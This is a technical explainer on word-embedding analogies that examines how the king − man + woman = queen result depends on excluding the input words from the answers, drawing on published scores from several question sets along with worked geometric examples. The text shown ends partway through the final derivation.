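# Evaluation artifacts behind the king − man + woman = queen demonstration

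## What does the king and queen demonstration claim, and how is it scored?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. A program learns the table from text, using only which words occur near each other. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and several co-authors reported that arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies. For example, if you start with the vector for king, subtract the one for man and add the one for woman, the result points to queen. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) calls this demonstration the "poster child" of word embeddings. The usual explanation, given in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020), is that subtracting man removes the "manness" from king and leaves royalty, and adding woman then adds some "womanness". By this explanation,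 the embedding has a direction for gender, and king and queen differ along it just as man and woman do.

However, king − man + woman does not exactly equal queen. A program picks the word nearest to the result, and the standard test does not allow it to pick king, man or woman.

### How a program learns word vectors

The best-known form of the demonstration uses vectors from word2vec, software that Mikolov's group at Google published in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) describes two versions. CBOW predicts a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors, while skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

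Skip-gram starts with random vectors and moves through the text one word at a time. At each word it picks out the neighbours within a window of, say, ten words to either side, sampling the distant ones less often. Every word has two vectors, one for when it stands in the middle (v) and one for when it is somebody else's neighbour (u). Computing a proper probability for each neighbour would mean going through the whole vocabulary at every step, and vocabularies run from a hundred thousand to ten million words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced that calculation with a cheaper one, negative sampling, in which the program only has to tell the real neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random. It adjusts the vectors to increase

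log σ(u · v) + log σ(−n₁ · v) + … + log σ(−nₖ · v)

Here u · v is the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists), σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and n₁ to nₖ are the neighbour vectors of the k random words. For large corpora, k can be as small as 2 to 5. Each step moves v slightly towards the words that occurred nearby and away from the random ones.

The program learns word vectors from text without being told what any word means. It pulls each word's vector towards those of the words that appear near it, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. For example, Rogers and colleagues point out that men and women both sit, sleep and drink, so one would expect the vectors for "man" and "woman" to be close.

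GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning released at Stanford in 2014, produces similar vectors by first counting how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. Most later analogy experiments use word2vec or GloVe vectors, often pretrained ones that anyone can download.

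### Cosine similarity, offsets and the offset method

To say that one word is "near" another, one needs a measure. The standard choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out.

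An offset is the difference between two words' vectors, such as woman − man. If queen − king were the same offset, the four words would form a parallelogram. The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson modelled analogies this way in 1973.

Levy and Goldberg (2014) write an analogy as a : a* :: b : b* in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*. In man : woman :: king : queen, a is man, a* is woman, b is king and b* is queen. Man and woman are the example pair, which shows the relation. King is the source word, to which the relation has to be applied, and queen is the target word. The program is given the first three words, called the input words, and has to find the fourth without being told the relation.

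If the offsets match, then b* should lie near b + a* − a. There is no reason for a word to sit at exactly that point, so the program tries every word x in the vocabulary and returns the one with the highest cosine:

answer = argmax over x of cos(x, b + a* − a)

This is the offset method. Levy and Goldberg named it 3CosAdd, and much of the literature uses that name.

### What the 2013 papers tested

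The king and queen example goes back to Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), which appeared before word2vec became famous and did not use it. Its vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a language model that reads text in order and predicts the next word. The network was trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The best result was 39.6% correct, from a combination of several networks with 1,600 numbers per word. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compresses a table of word counts, reached 16.5% at best. The result was impressive, since guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

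The headline score, however, measured performance on grammar. The 8,000 questions cover adjectives, nouns and verbs, and the relations that Levy and Goldberg list for them include comparatives, plurals, possessives and past tenses, but not gender. The score therefore doesn't show whether the king and queen example used to illustrate the idea was typical.

*Efficient Estimation* introduced a larger set of questions, now known as the Google analogy set, which did include a relation between masculine and feminine words. With the same training text and 640 numbers per word, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, compared with 9% and 36% for the recurrent network. The paper's best model, which used 1,000 numbers per word and was trained on six billion words of Google News, scored 65.6% overall. The follow-up paper on negative sampling reported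 61% with smaller vectors and less text, as well as 72% on a separate set of 3,218 questions about phrases (for example, Montreal is to the Montreal Canadiens as Toronto is to the Toronto Maple Leafs).

An answer counted as correct only if it was the exact expected word, so a synonym was a mistake. *Efficient Estimation* lists sample answers that would score about 60% by this standard. In that list, the offset from France to Paris takes Italy to Rome and Japan to Tokyo, but the offset from big to bigger takes small to "larger", and the offset from copper to Cu takes uranium to "plutonium". Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, rather than using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, so a single pair evidently gives a noisy estimate of what the pairs have in common.

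### The exclusion rule

Both word2vec papers state, in brackets, a condition on the search. In *Efficient Estimation* it reads "we discard the input question words during this search". In *Distributed Representations* it is "we discard the input words from the search". Written into the formula, the condition is a restriction on x:

answer = argmax over x ∉ {a, a*, b} of cos(x, b + a* − a)

So for king − man + woman the program first strikes out king, man and woman, and then picks the best of what remains.

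The introductions of the same two papers describe the result without the condition. According to the first, king − man + woman gives a vector "closest to the vector representation of the word Queen". According to the second, Madrid − Spain + France is closer to Paris "than to any other word vector". Read literally, both statements compare the result with every word in the vocabulary, including the input words, but the experiments never made that comparison. The authors probably considered the condition too obvious to repeat, since nobody who hears "man is to woman as king is to what?" would answer "king".

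Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, grants that a person would rule out the input words too, but objects to what people infer from the score. A heuristic built into the solver may well improve its answers, but that improvement comes from the solver, and the test was meant to measure how the embedding arranges its words. That seems right, especially for the slogan, whose whole appeal is that plain arithmetic gives the answer.

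Later papers present the rule differently. Levy and Goldberg define the vocabulary in their formula as "excluding the question words". Linzen gives the formula with and without the restriction and calls the unrestricted version "vanilla", while Rogers and colleagues call it "honest". Nissim and colleagues found the rule in the default code of word2vec and of gensim, a popular Python library for word vectors, so it applies even when users don't know about it. They suspected that few people in the field did. When they removed the rule, accuracy on the Google set fell from 0.71 to 0.21.

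The rule can also exclude a correct answer. The right answer to "snow is to white as sugar is to what?" is "white", but the program cannot give it because "white" is one of the input words.

### The question sets

Four collections account for most of the results in this literature.

| Set | Contents | Example | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR (Microsoft Research) | 8,000 questions on adjectives, nouns and verbs | good : best :: smart : smartest | Find the word in the whole vocabulary |
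| Google | 19,544 questions in 14 relations | brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter | Find the word in the whole vocabulary |
| SemEval-2012 Task 2 | 79 relations of meaning, each with a few model pairs | How well does wife : ring fit the pattern of king : crown? | Rank a given list of pairs |
| BATS (Bigger Analogy Test Set) | 40 relations of 50 pairs each | life : lifeless :: home : homeless | Find the word in the whole vocabulary |

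Most of an overall score on the Google set comes from questions that aren't about gender. The two relations that link capitals to countries have 5,030 questions, about a quarter of the total, while the gender relation has 506. Matching each of 23 word pairs with every other gives 506 questions, so the set's evidence about gender rests on 23 pairs. Levy and Goldberg got 76% of the gender questions right with word2vec vectors and a variant of the formula that multiplies and divides cosines where the offset method adds and subtracts them. In the same test they got about 15% on currencies and 91% on the better-known capitals.

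Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built BATS to correct this imbalance. It has ten relations in each of four categories: inflection (student : students), word formation (life : lifeless), dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites (sofa : couch), and general knowledge, which includes actor : actress. For relations of meaning, it accepts several answers where several are right, and for grammatical relations, it leaves out words that can be more than one part of speech. Even so, GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored only 28.5% on BATS, so the method owes some of its fame to the relations that the first large test happened to contain.

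SemEval differs from the others because the program never searches the vocabulary. It receives a list of word pairs and has to rank them by how well they fit a relation. Levy and Goldberg discovered, and the original authors confirmed, that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had used another formula for this set, one that their paper did not mention. It compares only the directions of the two offsets:

score of x = cos(x − b, a* − a)

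Comparing direction alone does better than the offset method on SemEval, scoring 45% against 38% with word2vec vectors. On the Google set it does much worse, 15% against 63%. Levy and Goldberg's explanation is that when the answer can be any word in the vocabulary, direction alone will find feminine words for man : woman :: king : ? but not necessarily royal ones. The SemEval lists contain only pairs of related words, so the method doesn't have to check for closeness. This is an early hint that the offset method's good scores on open-vocabulary questions depend on more than the direction of the offset.

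### Three claims in one slogan

"King minus man plus woman is queen" can mean any of the following:

1. Of all the words in the vocabulary, queen is the nearest to the sum.
2. Queen is the nearest to the sum once king, man and woman are out of the running.
3. The offsets woman − man and queen − king are parallel.

The word2vec papers assert the first in their introductions, and their accuracy figures measure the second. People usually mean the third when they speak of a gender direction.

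If queen is the nearest of all words to king − man + woman, it is also the nearest once the input words are excluded, but the converse does not hold. Whether the offsets woman − man and queen − king are parallel is a separate question. A made-up embedding with two numbers per word shows the difference. Let man be (2, 8), woman (2, 9), king (10, 2) and queen (10, 5). Then woman − man is (0, 1) and queen − king is (0, 3), so the offsets are parallel. But king − man + woman is (10, 3), which has a cosine of 0.996 with king and 0.985 with queen. The nearest word is therefore king, and queen is the answer only because the rule excludes king.

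If queen is then moved to (10, 1), the offset queen − king becomes (0, −1), the opposite of woman − man. The cosine between queen and the sum hardly changes, at 0.982, while those for man and woman are about 0.5. Unless another word has a higher cosine with the sum, the program still returns "queen" and the question is still scored as correct.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and many other words that could be nearer to the sum, so the toy case proves only that a correct answer is possible without a shared direction. Linzen explains that this could happen in practice when the two words of the example pair are very similar. Their offset is then small, and the word nearest to the sum may just be the source word's nearest neighbour. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often enough to matter, and those below test the three claims in turn. The claim that queen is nearest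 of all is the easiest to check, since it only requires switching the exclusion rule off.

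## What happens when the input words are allowed as answers?

When the input words are allowed as answers, the nearest word to king − man + woman is king, at least in the word2vec vectors that Google trained on news text. In *How do I subtract and add vectors with gensim KeyedVectors?*, Thormeyer (2021) asked the gensim mailing list why two ways of doing this sum gave different answers. Gensim's analogy function returned queen, with a cosine of 0.712, while adding and subtracting the vectors by hand and then looking up the nearest word returned king, at 0.799. Gordon Mohr replied that the code was broadly right, but that the analogy function excludes the input words and the plain lookup doesn't. The function also scales every vector to length 1 before adding, so the two cosines aren't strictly comparable. Huber reported on the Netherlands eScience Center's blog in 2019 that queen comes second,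 and complained that many courses teach the example without mentioning this.

King and queen could be an unlucky case, so several researchers have rerun whole question sets without the rule.

### Results on the Google and MSR sets

Linzen used skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. With the input words excluded, the offset method answered 60% of the Google set correctly. When they were allowed, the nearest word was the source word (king in the standing example) in 93% of the questions, a* (woman) in another 5%, and never a (man). The correct answer was therefore nearest in at most about 2% of the questions. Rogers and colleagues note that Linzen's accuracy fell to zero on nine of the set's relations.

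Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, ran the same comparison on pretrained GloVe vectors, which come in several sizes, all trained on the same six billion words of Wikipedia and news. Schluter also ran the test with and without first scaling the vectors to length 1, which most software does. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| GloVe vectors | Google, rule on | Google, rule off | MSR, rule on | MSR, rule off |
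|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 numbers, scaled to length 1 | 46.24 | 30.43 | 35.56 | 20.36 |
| 50 numbers, original lengths | 20.58 | 17.96 | 10.01 | 6.90 |
| 100 numbers, scaled to length 1 | 63.19 | 33.47 | 55.09 | 24.87 |
| 100 numbers, original lengths | 49.92 | 34.44 | 35.58 | 18.06 |
| 300 numbers, scaled to length 1 | 71.85 | 19.42 | 61.64 | 11.85 |
| 300 numbers, original lengths | 65.32 | 25.94 | 51.58 | 12.84 |

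In the usual setting, with 300 numbers per word and all vectors scaled, the rule excluding input words accounts for 52 points on the Google set and 50 on MSR. When the program wrongly returned an input word, it was the source word 99% of the time. Among the scaled vectors, the 300-number version scores much higher than the others with the rule and lowest without it. Choosing among them by standard analogy score would therefore favor the one that is worst at the literal arithmetic. The rule changes nothing on SemEval, because the program only ranks a list of pairs.

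The drop from 0.71 to 0.21 mentioned earlier, which Nissim and colleagues found for the Google News vectors, is averaged over the relations. If every question counts equally, the drop is from 0.74 to 0.21. The multiplicative version of the formula did better without the rule, falling only from 0.75 to 0.47. In both of the wrong answers that Nissim and colleagues quote here, the program returned the source word, although they write some analogies in a different order. It answered "king" to man : king :: woman : ? and "new" to short : shorter :: new : ?

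### Results on BATS

Rogers and colleagues found that allowing the input words as answers cut accuracy with GloVe vectors from 26.1% to 6.0% on the harder BATS questions. Accuracy on inflections such as student : students, by far the easiest category, fell from 59.5% to 10.5%, and accuracy on word formation fell from 8.2% to 0.3%. The source word was the most common answer in all four categories. In word formation and general knowledge, a* was also returned, in under 30% of cases.

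Excluding the input words makes less difference if an answer counts as correct whenever the target is among the three nearest words. Accuracy is then 38.8% when the input words are excluded and 34.0% when they are allowed, and for inflections it is 79.5% and 72.2%. So in most of the questions that the method solves with the input words excluded, the target ranks just behind one or two of them, as queen ranks behind king. The claim that the target is the nearest word is literally wrong, but when the standard test gives a correct answer, the sum is usually close to the target.

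Rogers and colleagues also tried LRCos, a method that Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka published in 2016. It learns from many example pairs what the target words have in common, then looks for a word that belongs to that class and is close to the source word. For king − man + woman, it looks for the word nearest to king among words that resemble sister, wife and woman. LRCos scored 44.3% with the input words excluded and 44.7% with them allowed. It doesn't need the exclusion rule because king fits poorly in the class of female words. The comparison is uneven, because LRCos learns from dozens of examples and the offset method uses one pair. But the result shows that an embedding can hold enough information to reject the source word even where adding an offset doesn't.

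*Analogies minus analogy test* (Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar, 2020) reports the widest comparison, using BATS to test six embeddings. These were word2vec, GloVe, two embeddings that draw on dictionaries or databases of general knowledge (dict2vec and Numberbatch), and the fixed word vectors inside two language models, BERT and GPT-2. Each cell gives the percentage correct with the rule, then without it.

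| Embedding | Inflection | Word formation | General knowledge | Dictionary relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (Google News) | 68.6 → 9.9 | 15.8 → 0.5 | 19.8 → 20.3 | 6.3 → 0.6 |
| GloVe | 64.5 → 22.4 | 16.7 → 2.2 | 28.1 → 12.2 | 8.0 → 0.8 |
| dict2vec | 50.3 → 0.1 | 12.7 → 0.0 | 16.2 → 5.0 | 3.0 → 0.6 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 → 22.6 | 6.0 → 2.9 | 5.6 → 6.6 | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 → 1.8 | 28.8 → 22.9 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 1.5 |
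| GPT-2 | 11.9 → 1.9 | 35.9 → 24.8 | 1.4 → 5.0 | 0.3 → 1.1 |

When the input words are allowed as answers, inflection scores fall in every embedding, though Numberbatch keeps well over half of its score. BERT and GPT-2 keep most of their word formation scores, so the offset method does not always depend on excluding the input words. Fournier and colleagues don't explain this exception. Even more oddly, four of the six embeddings score slightly higher on general knowledge when the input words are allowed.

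### Why the scores differ between papers

On the Google set alone, unrestricted scores for the offset method range from about 2% at most (Linzen) to 34% (Schluter's 100-number vectors). Linzen and Nissim and colleagues used the same questions and formula, but the score was almost zero with Linzen's vectors and about 20% with the Google News vectors that Nissim and colleagues used. None of these papers isolates the cause, but the number of values per word can make a large difference. In Schluter's tests, with the same training text and scaling, going from 100 to 300 numbers per word lowered the unrestricted score from 33% to 19%. Training text, window size and vocabulary also differ between the papers, so there is no single figure for how much the rule contributes.

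Scores are much lower on the BATS questions than on the Google set, but both lose just over two-thirds of their value when the input words are allowed as answers. Fournier and colleagues, using the same Google News vectors as Nissim and colleagues, found that the average score over all 40 BATS relations fell from about 28% to 8%. On the Google set, the score fell from 71% to 21%.

The multiplicative formula loses less because, as Nissim and colleagues explain, no single large term can dominate it. In a made-up example, king has a cosine of 0.65 with queen, 0.25 with man and 0.15 with woman, while queen has 0.15 with man and 0.30 with woman. For vectors of length 1, the offset method ranks each candidate by its cosine with king, plus its cosine with woman, minus its cosine with man. King's cosine with itself is 1, so king scores 1 + 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.90 and beats queen's 0.65 + 0.30 − 0.15 =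 0.80. The multiplicative formula multiplies and divides instead, so king gets 1 × 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60 and queen gets 0.65 × 0.30 / 0.15 = 1.30. King's perfect match with itself no longer makes up for its weak match with woman. Even so, the formula gets fewer than half of the Google questions right when the input words are allowed as answers.

Scaling the vectors to length 1, usually called normalisation, also affects the result. Cosine ignores length, but the program adds and subtracts the vectors before it takes any cosine, and a longer vector pulls the sum further in its own direction. In the made-up example from earlier, man is (2, 8), woman is (2, 9), king is (10, 2) and queen is (10, 5). Without scaling, the sum is (10, 3), which lies at 16.7° to the horizontal axis, between king at 11.3° and queen at 26.6°. Man and woman point in almost the same direction and differ mainly in length,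 so scaling removes most of the difference between them and moves the sum to 12.0°, within a degree of king.

Schluter objects to normalisation because it discards information of this kind. Before scaling, the GloVe vectors had average lengths between about 4 and 5, with variation from word to word. Without scaling, the standard score on the Google set fell from 46% to 21% for the 50-number vectors, and Schluter concludes that much of the success in analogy tests came from giving all word vectors the same length. That seems too strong for the 300-number vectors people normally use. For these, scaling adds 6.5 points to the standard Google score, far less than the exclusion rule does, and it lowers the score when the rule is off. There is also a reasonable case for scaling, since it gives the three input words equal weight in a test that ignores length at the end anyway. Still, two papers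 can report different accuracies for the same vectors because only one scaled them first.

### Questions whose right answer is an input word

Like snow : white :: sugar : white, some other BATS questions have the same word as a* for their answer. Rogers and colleagues find them among the relations that link countries to languages, things to colours, and animals to their young and their shelters. For example, Bolivia and Peru are both paired with Spanish.

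Their GloVe results show the rule's effect on these questions. Accuracy generally rises as a* and b* become more similar, and is about 60% when their cosine similarity is between 0.6 and 0.8. Above 0.9, where the two are often the same word, it drops to 10%. It probably stays above zero because BATS sometimes accepts more than one answer. For example, a dog is both a mammal and a canine, so if the rule excludes one of these answers, the other can still count as correct.

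Nissim and colleagues give examples in which the right answer is one of the input words. Singapore is the capital of Singapore, and the past tense of "split" is "split", so in those cases the program should return the third input word. In silver : gold :: bronze : silver, the answer is the first word. The Google set has no such cases, because every question in it uses four different words.

These questions explain the general knowledge column in Fournier and colleagues' results. If no accepted answer is an input word, switching off the rule that excludes input words can't improve the result, because adding candidates never moves a word up the ranking. Any rise in the average must therefore come from questions where an input word is correct. For word2vec, the gains on those questions were slightly larger than the losses on the others, and the score rose from 19.8% to 20.3%. Accuracy also rises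 in Rogers and colleagues' results when the test accepts a target anywhere in the top 15, from 54.2% with the rule to 56.0% without it.

The program can get answers right by copying a word from the example pair, so the 20.3% does not show that the offset method works on general knowledge. For the sugar question, the program computes sugar + white − snow. If the vectors for sugar and snow are similar, they largely cancel, and the result is close to white whether or not the embedding contains anything about the colour of sugar. The program might also return white for snow : white :: coal : ?, where it would be wrong. The standard test marks every question like the sugar one as a failure in advance, while the unrestricted test gives credit for copying whenever the copied word happens to be right. For relations with many repeated answers, neither score is a good measure of what the embedding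 contains.

### The case for the exclusion rule

There are reasons to keep the rule besides the fact that people also rule out the input words. Nissim and colleagues point out that Peter Turney's 2012 conditions for an analogy imply that a* and b* are different words, so by that definition snow : white :: sugar : white isn't an analogy. Mohr told Thormeyer that the analogy tests only need queen to be the next-closest word. That is right if the aim is a tool that completes analogies, because its users don't need "king" as an answer and excluding it does no harm.

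Linzen objects that excluding the input words from the possible answers helps the solver and is not evidence about the embedding. The objection would matter little if the exclusion only caught an occasional slip, but it removed the winning word in 98% of the questions in Linzen's own test. After ruling out "king", a person still has to work out that the answer is a female ruler, while a program just takes the next word on its list. Schluter argues more bluntly that if embeddings were really good at the test, they wouldn't need the exclusion.

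Excluding the input words is still standard, but writers now state the rule more openly. In *Embeddings*, a chapter in the 2025 draft of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin warn that the closest word is usually an input word or a variant of one. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) calls the success of vector arithmetic somewhat fragile for the same reason. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), which compares eleven older and newer embedding models on BATS, excludes the input words for every method and says so.

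Excluding the three input words is not always enough. Gladkova and colleagues found that when their count-based embeddings got a question about meaning wrong, the answer was typically another form of an input word. For cherry : red :: potato : ?, the embeddings returned "potatoes" instead of "brown". The researchers suggested excluding such forms too. That would help with colours, but it would make every question about plurals impossible, since the right answer to student : students :: potato : ? is "potatoes". Whoever sets the exclusions would have to know the relation beforehand, but the program is supposed to infer it from the example pair. The error also fits the other results, in which the offset seldom moves the sum far enough from the source word for another word to be nearer.

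## Why does the sum stay closest to king?

When king is allowed as an answer, it starts with an advantage because its cosine with itself is 1. For vectors of length 1, a short calculation shows how closely the offsets woman − man and queen − king must match for queen to win.

### The sum as three similarities

The program looks for the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with b + a* − a. If every word vector has length 1, that cosine is

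cos(x, b + a* − a) = (x · b − x · a + x · a*) / ‖b + a* − a‖

The length on the bottom is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one wins. The dot products on top are now cosines. Levy and Goldberg therefore rewrote the offset method as a search for the word x that maximises

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

For king − man + woman, the program looks for a word that is similar to king and woman but not to man. It needs only the similarities between individual words, so it could answer every question from a table of them without calculating an offset. Levy and Goldberg find the method much less puzzling in this form.

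The three cosine terms have equal weight, but one can vary much more between candidates than the others. In Levy and Goldberg's example, London : England :: Baghdad : ?, their word2vec vectors gave "Mosul" instead of "Iraq". Iraq is slightly more similar to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130) and slightly less similar to London (0.130 against 0.141). Together, these differences put Iraq ahead by about 0.03. But Mosul's cosine with Baghdad is 0.755 and Iraq's is only 0.631, a difference of 0.12 that gives Mosul the higher total. The source word has an even larger advantage on this term than a neighbour like Mosul, because its cosine with itself is 1.

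### When queen beats king

By this formula, the scores of king (b) and queen (b*) are

king: 1 − cos(b, a) + cos(b, a*)

queen: cos(b*, b) − cos(b*, a) + cos(b*, a*)

Subtracting king's score from queen's shows that queen is ahead if

(a* − a) · (b* − b) > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The left side is the dot product of the two offsets, which measures how much more the step from man to woman favours queen than king. The right side is king's advantage from being the source word.

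The condition is easier to picture in terms of lengths and angles. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of b* − b is 2 − 2 cos(b, b*), so the right side is half of ‖b* − b‖². The left side is the product of the two offsets' lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them. Dividing both sides by the two lengths gives

cos θ > ‖b* − b‖ / (2 ‖a* − a‖)

If the two offsets are equally long, cos θ has to exceed 1/2, so they must lie within 60° of each other.

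*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), a paper on gender bias in embeddings, points out that for vectors of length 1, the word with the highest cosine is also the word at the smallest distance. The sum starts at king and moves by woman − man. Movement at right angles to the straight line from king to queen doesn't change which word is nearer, so the sum is nearer to queen only if it moves more than halfway along that line. An offset as long as this line but pointing 60° away from it gets exactly halfway.

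The longer woman − man is relative to queen − king, the less closely the two offsets have to align for the sum to be closer to queen than to king. If woman − man is twice as long, any angle between them below about 75° is enough. If it is half as long, even a parallel offset only reaches the halfway point between king and queen, and if it is shorter still, the sum is always closer to king. This happened in the toy embedding with two numbers per word, where woman − man was a third as long as queen − king.

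The same subtraction shows when a* (woman) beats b (king). Most terms cancel, and a* is ahead exactly when

cos(a, b) > cos(a, a*)

So the sum is closer to woman than to king only if man is closer to king than to woman, which is unlikely. But snow may well be closer to sugar than to white, so the nearest word for snow : white :: sugar : ? can be white. Countries may also be closer to other countries than to their languages, which would explain why a* appeared as an answer in the general knowledge questions of BATS.

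### A worked example

*Word2Vec* (Church, 2016) lists the program's ten best answers to man : woman :: king : ? for the Google News vectors, with each answer's cosines to the three input words. The table below shows six of these answers and adds the input words. The cosines among the input words (king–man 0.23, king–woman 0.13 and man–woman 0.77) are illustrative.

| Candidate | Cosine with king | Cosine with man | Cosine with woman | Score |
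|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| queen | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| monarch | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| princess | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| crown prince | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| prince | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| kings | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| woman | 0.13 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| man | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

A word's score is its cosine with king, minus its cosine with man, plus its cosine with woman. With these values, the sum has a length of about 1.12, and dividing the scores by that length gives cosines of 0.71 for queen and 0.80 for king, consistent with Thormeyer's.

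For the sum to be closer to queen than to king, the dot product of the offsets woman − man and queen − king would have to exceed 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. It is 0.32 − 0.13 − 0.17 + 0.23 = 0.25, so king scores 0.10 higher than queen. The offsets have lengths of √(2 − 2 × 0.77) ≈ 0.68 and √(2 − 2 × 0.65) ≈ 0.84, so the cosine between them is 0.25 / (0.68 × 0.84) ≈ 0.44, an angle of about 64°. Queen would score higher only if the cosine were above 0.84 / (2 × 0.68) ≈ 0.62, an angle of less than about 52°. Measured along the line from king to queen, the sum is 36% of the way to queen, and it would have to be more than 50% of the way to be closer to queen.

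The exclusion rule removes king from the candidates, so queen ranks first with a score of 0.80, well ahead of monarch at 0.70. The rule doesn't change the vectors, so the angle between the offsets is still 64° and the sum is no closer to queen than before.

The offset is needed to get the right answer in this case. Ranked by similarity to king alone, "kings" would come first with 0.71, and queen would lead monarch by only 0.01. Adding woman and subtracting man raises queen's score by 0.15 and monarch's by 0.06, and lowers the score of "kings" by 0.12. But 0.65 of queen's 0.80 comes from its similarity to king, and Church's top ten also includes sultan, which has little relation to the query beyond its closeness to king.

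*Man is to Computer Programmer* describes a stranger result of excluding the source word. The goal was to generate many analogies of the form he : x :: she : y. For many words x, the word that best fits the parallelogram is x itself, so x had to be excluded, and the program then often chose a close neighbour of x. In most such cases it also produced the reverse analogy, he : y :: she : x. Both can't be right, since if y is the feminine counterpart of x, x is not the feminine counterpart of y. The program produces both because the two words are so similar that each is a good answer for the other, whether the offset is added or subtracted.

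### Is the offset too short?

Rogers and colleagues suggested that the source word is so often closest to the sum on BATS because adding the offset typically has "a very small effect" on its vector. They thought that singular and plural forms might be so similar that subtracting one from the other leaves a nearly null vector. Schluter also concluded from the GloVe results that the words of a pair are often so close together that they cancel out.

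Fournier and colleagues reply that this cannot be the cause, because the two offsets in a question have similar lengths. If queen − king is long enough to get from king to queen, then woman − man should be long enough too. They also checked the lengths in the Google News vectors by calculating what would make up the score if the two offsets in each question were identical. The offsets contributed about as much as the similarity of source and target did. They infer that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors, and that the problem is that the two offsets in a question aren't parallel enough.

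Offsets between similar words are longer than one might expect. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 are very similar by the standards of these embeddings, but their offset is 0.45 long. The cosine would have to be 0.995 for the offset to be only a tenth as long as the word vectors.

The condition for queen to beat king depends on the ratio of the two offsets' lengths, not on the length of either. Suppose that man and woman have a cosine of 0.98, and so do king and queen. The offset from man to woman is then only 0.2 long, but queen is also only 0.2 away from king, so the two offsets must still lie within 60° of each other. A short offset therefore doesn't by itself keep the sum closest to the source word, but it does help explain why the standard test goes so well for plurals, where the answer may simply be the source word's nearest neighbour, as Linzen warned.

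A weaker version of the short-offset explanation does hold: the example pair's offset can be too short compared with the other pair's. This affects the result in the worked example. Swapping the pairs gives king : queen :: man : ?, and the program computes man + queen − king. The angle between the offsets is still 64°, but the program now adds the longer offset, from king to queen, and the distance it needs to cover, from man to woman, is shorter. Woman scores 0.77 + 0.32 − 0.13 = 0.96 and man scores 1 + 0.17 − 0.23 = 0.94, so the right answer ranks above the source word without any exclusion rule.

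Unequal offset lengths can't explain why the source word wins almost every time. If two offsets are within 60° of each other, the target beats the source word in at least one of the question's two forms, the original or the one with the word pairs swapped. BATS contains both forms of every question, and so does at least half of the Google set. If offsets were always within 60° of each other, the target would therefore beat the source word in at least a quarter of the Google questions. Linzen found that the source word was the nearest word of all in 93% of them, so most offsets must be more than 60° apart, at least if Linzen's vectors had similar lengths. Fournier and colleagues also measured low similarity between offsets in the Google News vectors. Even for inflections, the best of the four BATS categories, the average cosine is about 0.3, while offsets of equal length need a cosine above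 0.5 for the target to beat the source word.

Rogers and colleagues also report a result that is hard to square with a negligible offset. They asked for the counterpart of "marry" in the relation that adds "re-" to a verb, using ten different example pairs and excluding the input words. If the offset had almost no effect, the program should have given the same answer every time, namely the nearest neighbour of "marry". Instead it gave six different answers:

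- acquire : reacquire led to "fiancée"
- tell : retell led to "betrothed"
- engage : reengage led to "eloped"
- three pairs led to "marries" and three to "marrying"
- apply : reapply led to "remarry", the only correct answer

The source word and the target were the same in all ten questions, so the different answers must come from the offsets. Rogers and colleagues make this point and conclude that the offsets differ between pairs. Fournier and colleagues give a similar diagnosis.

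A longer step would help. With the cosines in the table, adding 1.5 times the offset would give queen 0.875 and king 0.85, and queen would beat every word listed. But the longer the step, the less the source word counts, and eventually the program looks only for the most feminine word. *Man is to Computer Programmer* reports that when only the direction matters, with he and she as the example pair, the best match for the vast majority of words is "her".

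### Where the sum goes

In the worked example, the sum is about 37° from king, which is far given that king and queen are only 49° apart. The offset moves king a long way, but mostly not towards queen. Of the offset's length of 0.68, only 0.30 is along the line from king to queen, and 0.61 is at right angles to it. (These are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, so they don't add up to 0.68.) King is still the closest word because no other word is near the sum. Fournier and colleagues infer that in analogies generally, the offset likewise moves the source word in a direction that is far from every word in the vocabulary.

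They also break queen's score down in a way that separates closeness from direction. Write oₐ for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. Since b* is b + o_b, the score is

b* · (b + oₐ) = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b

- b · b* is the within-pair similarity, which is 0.65 in the worked example.
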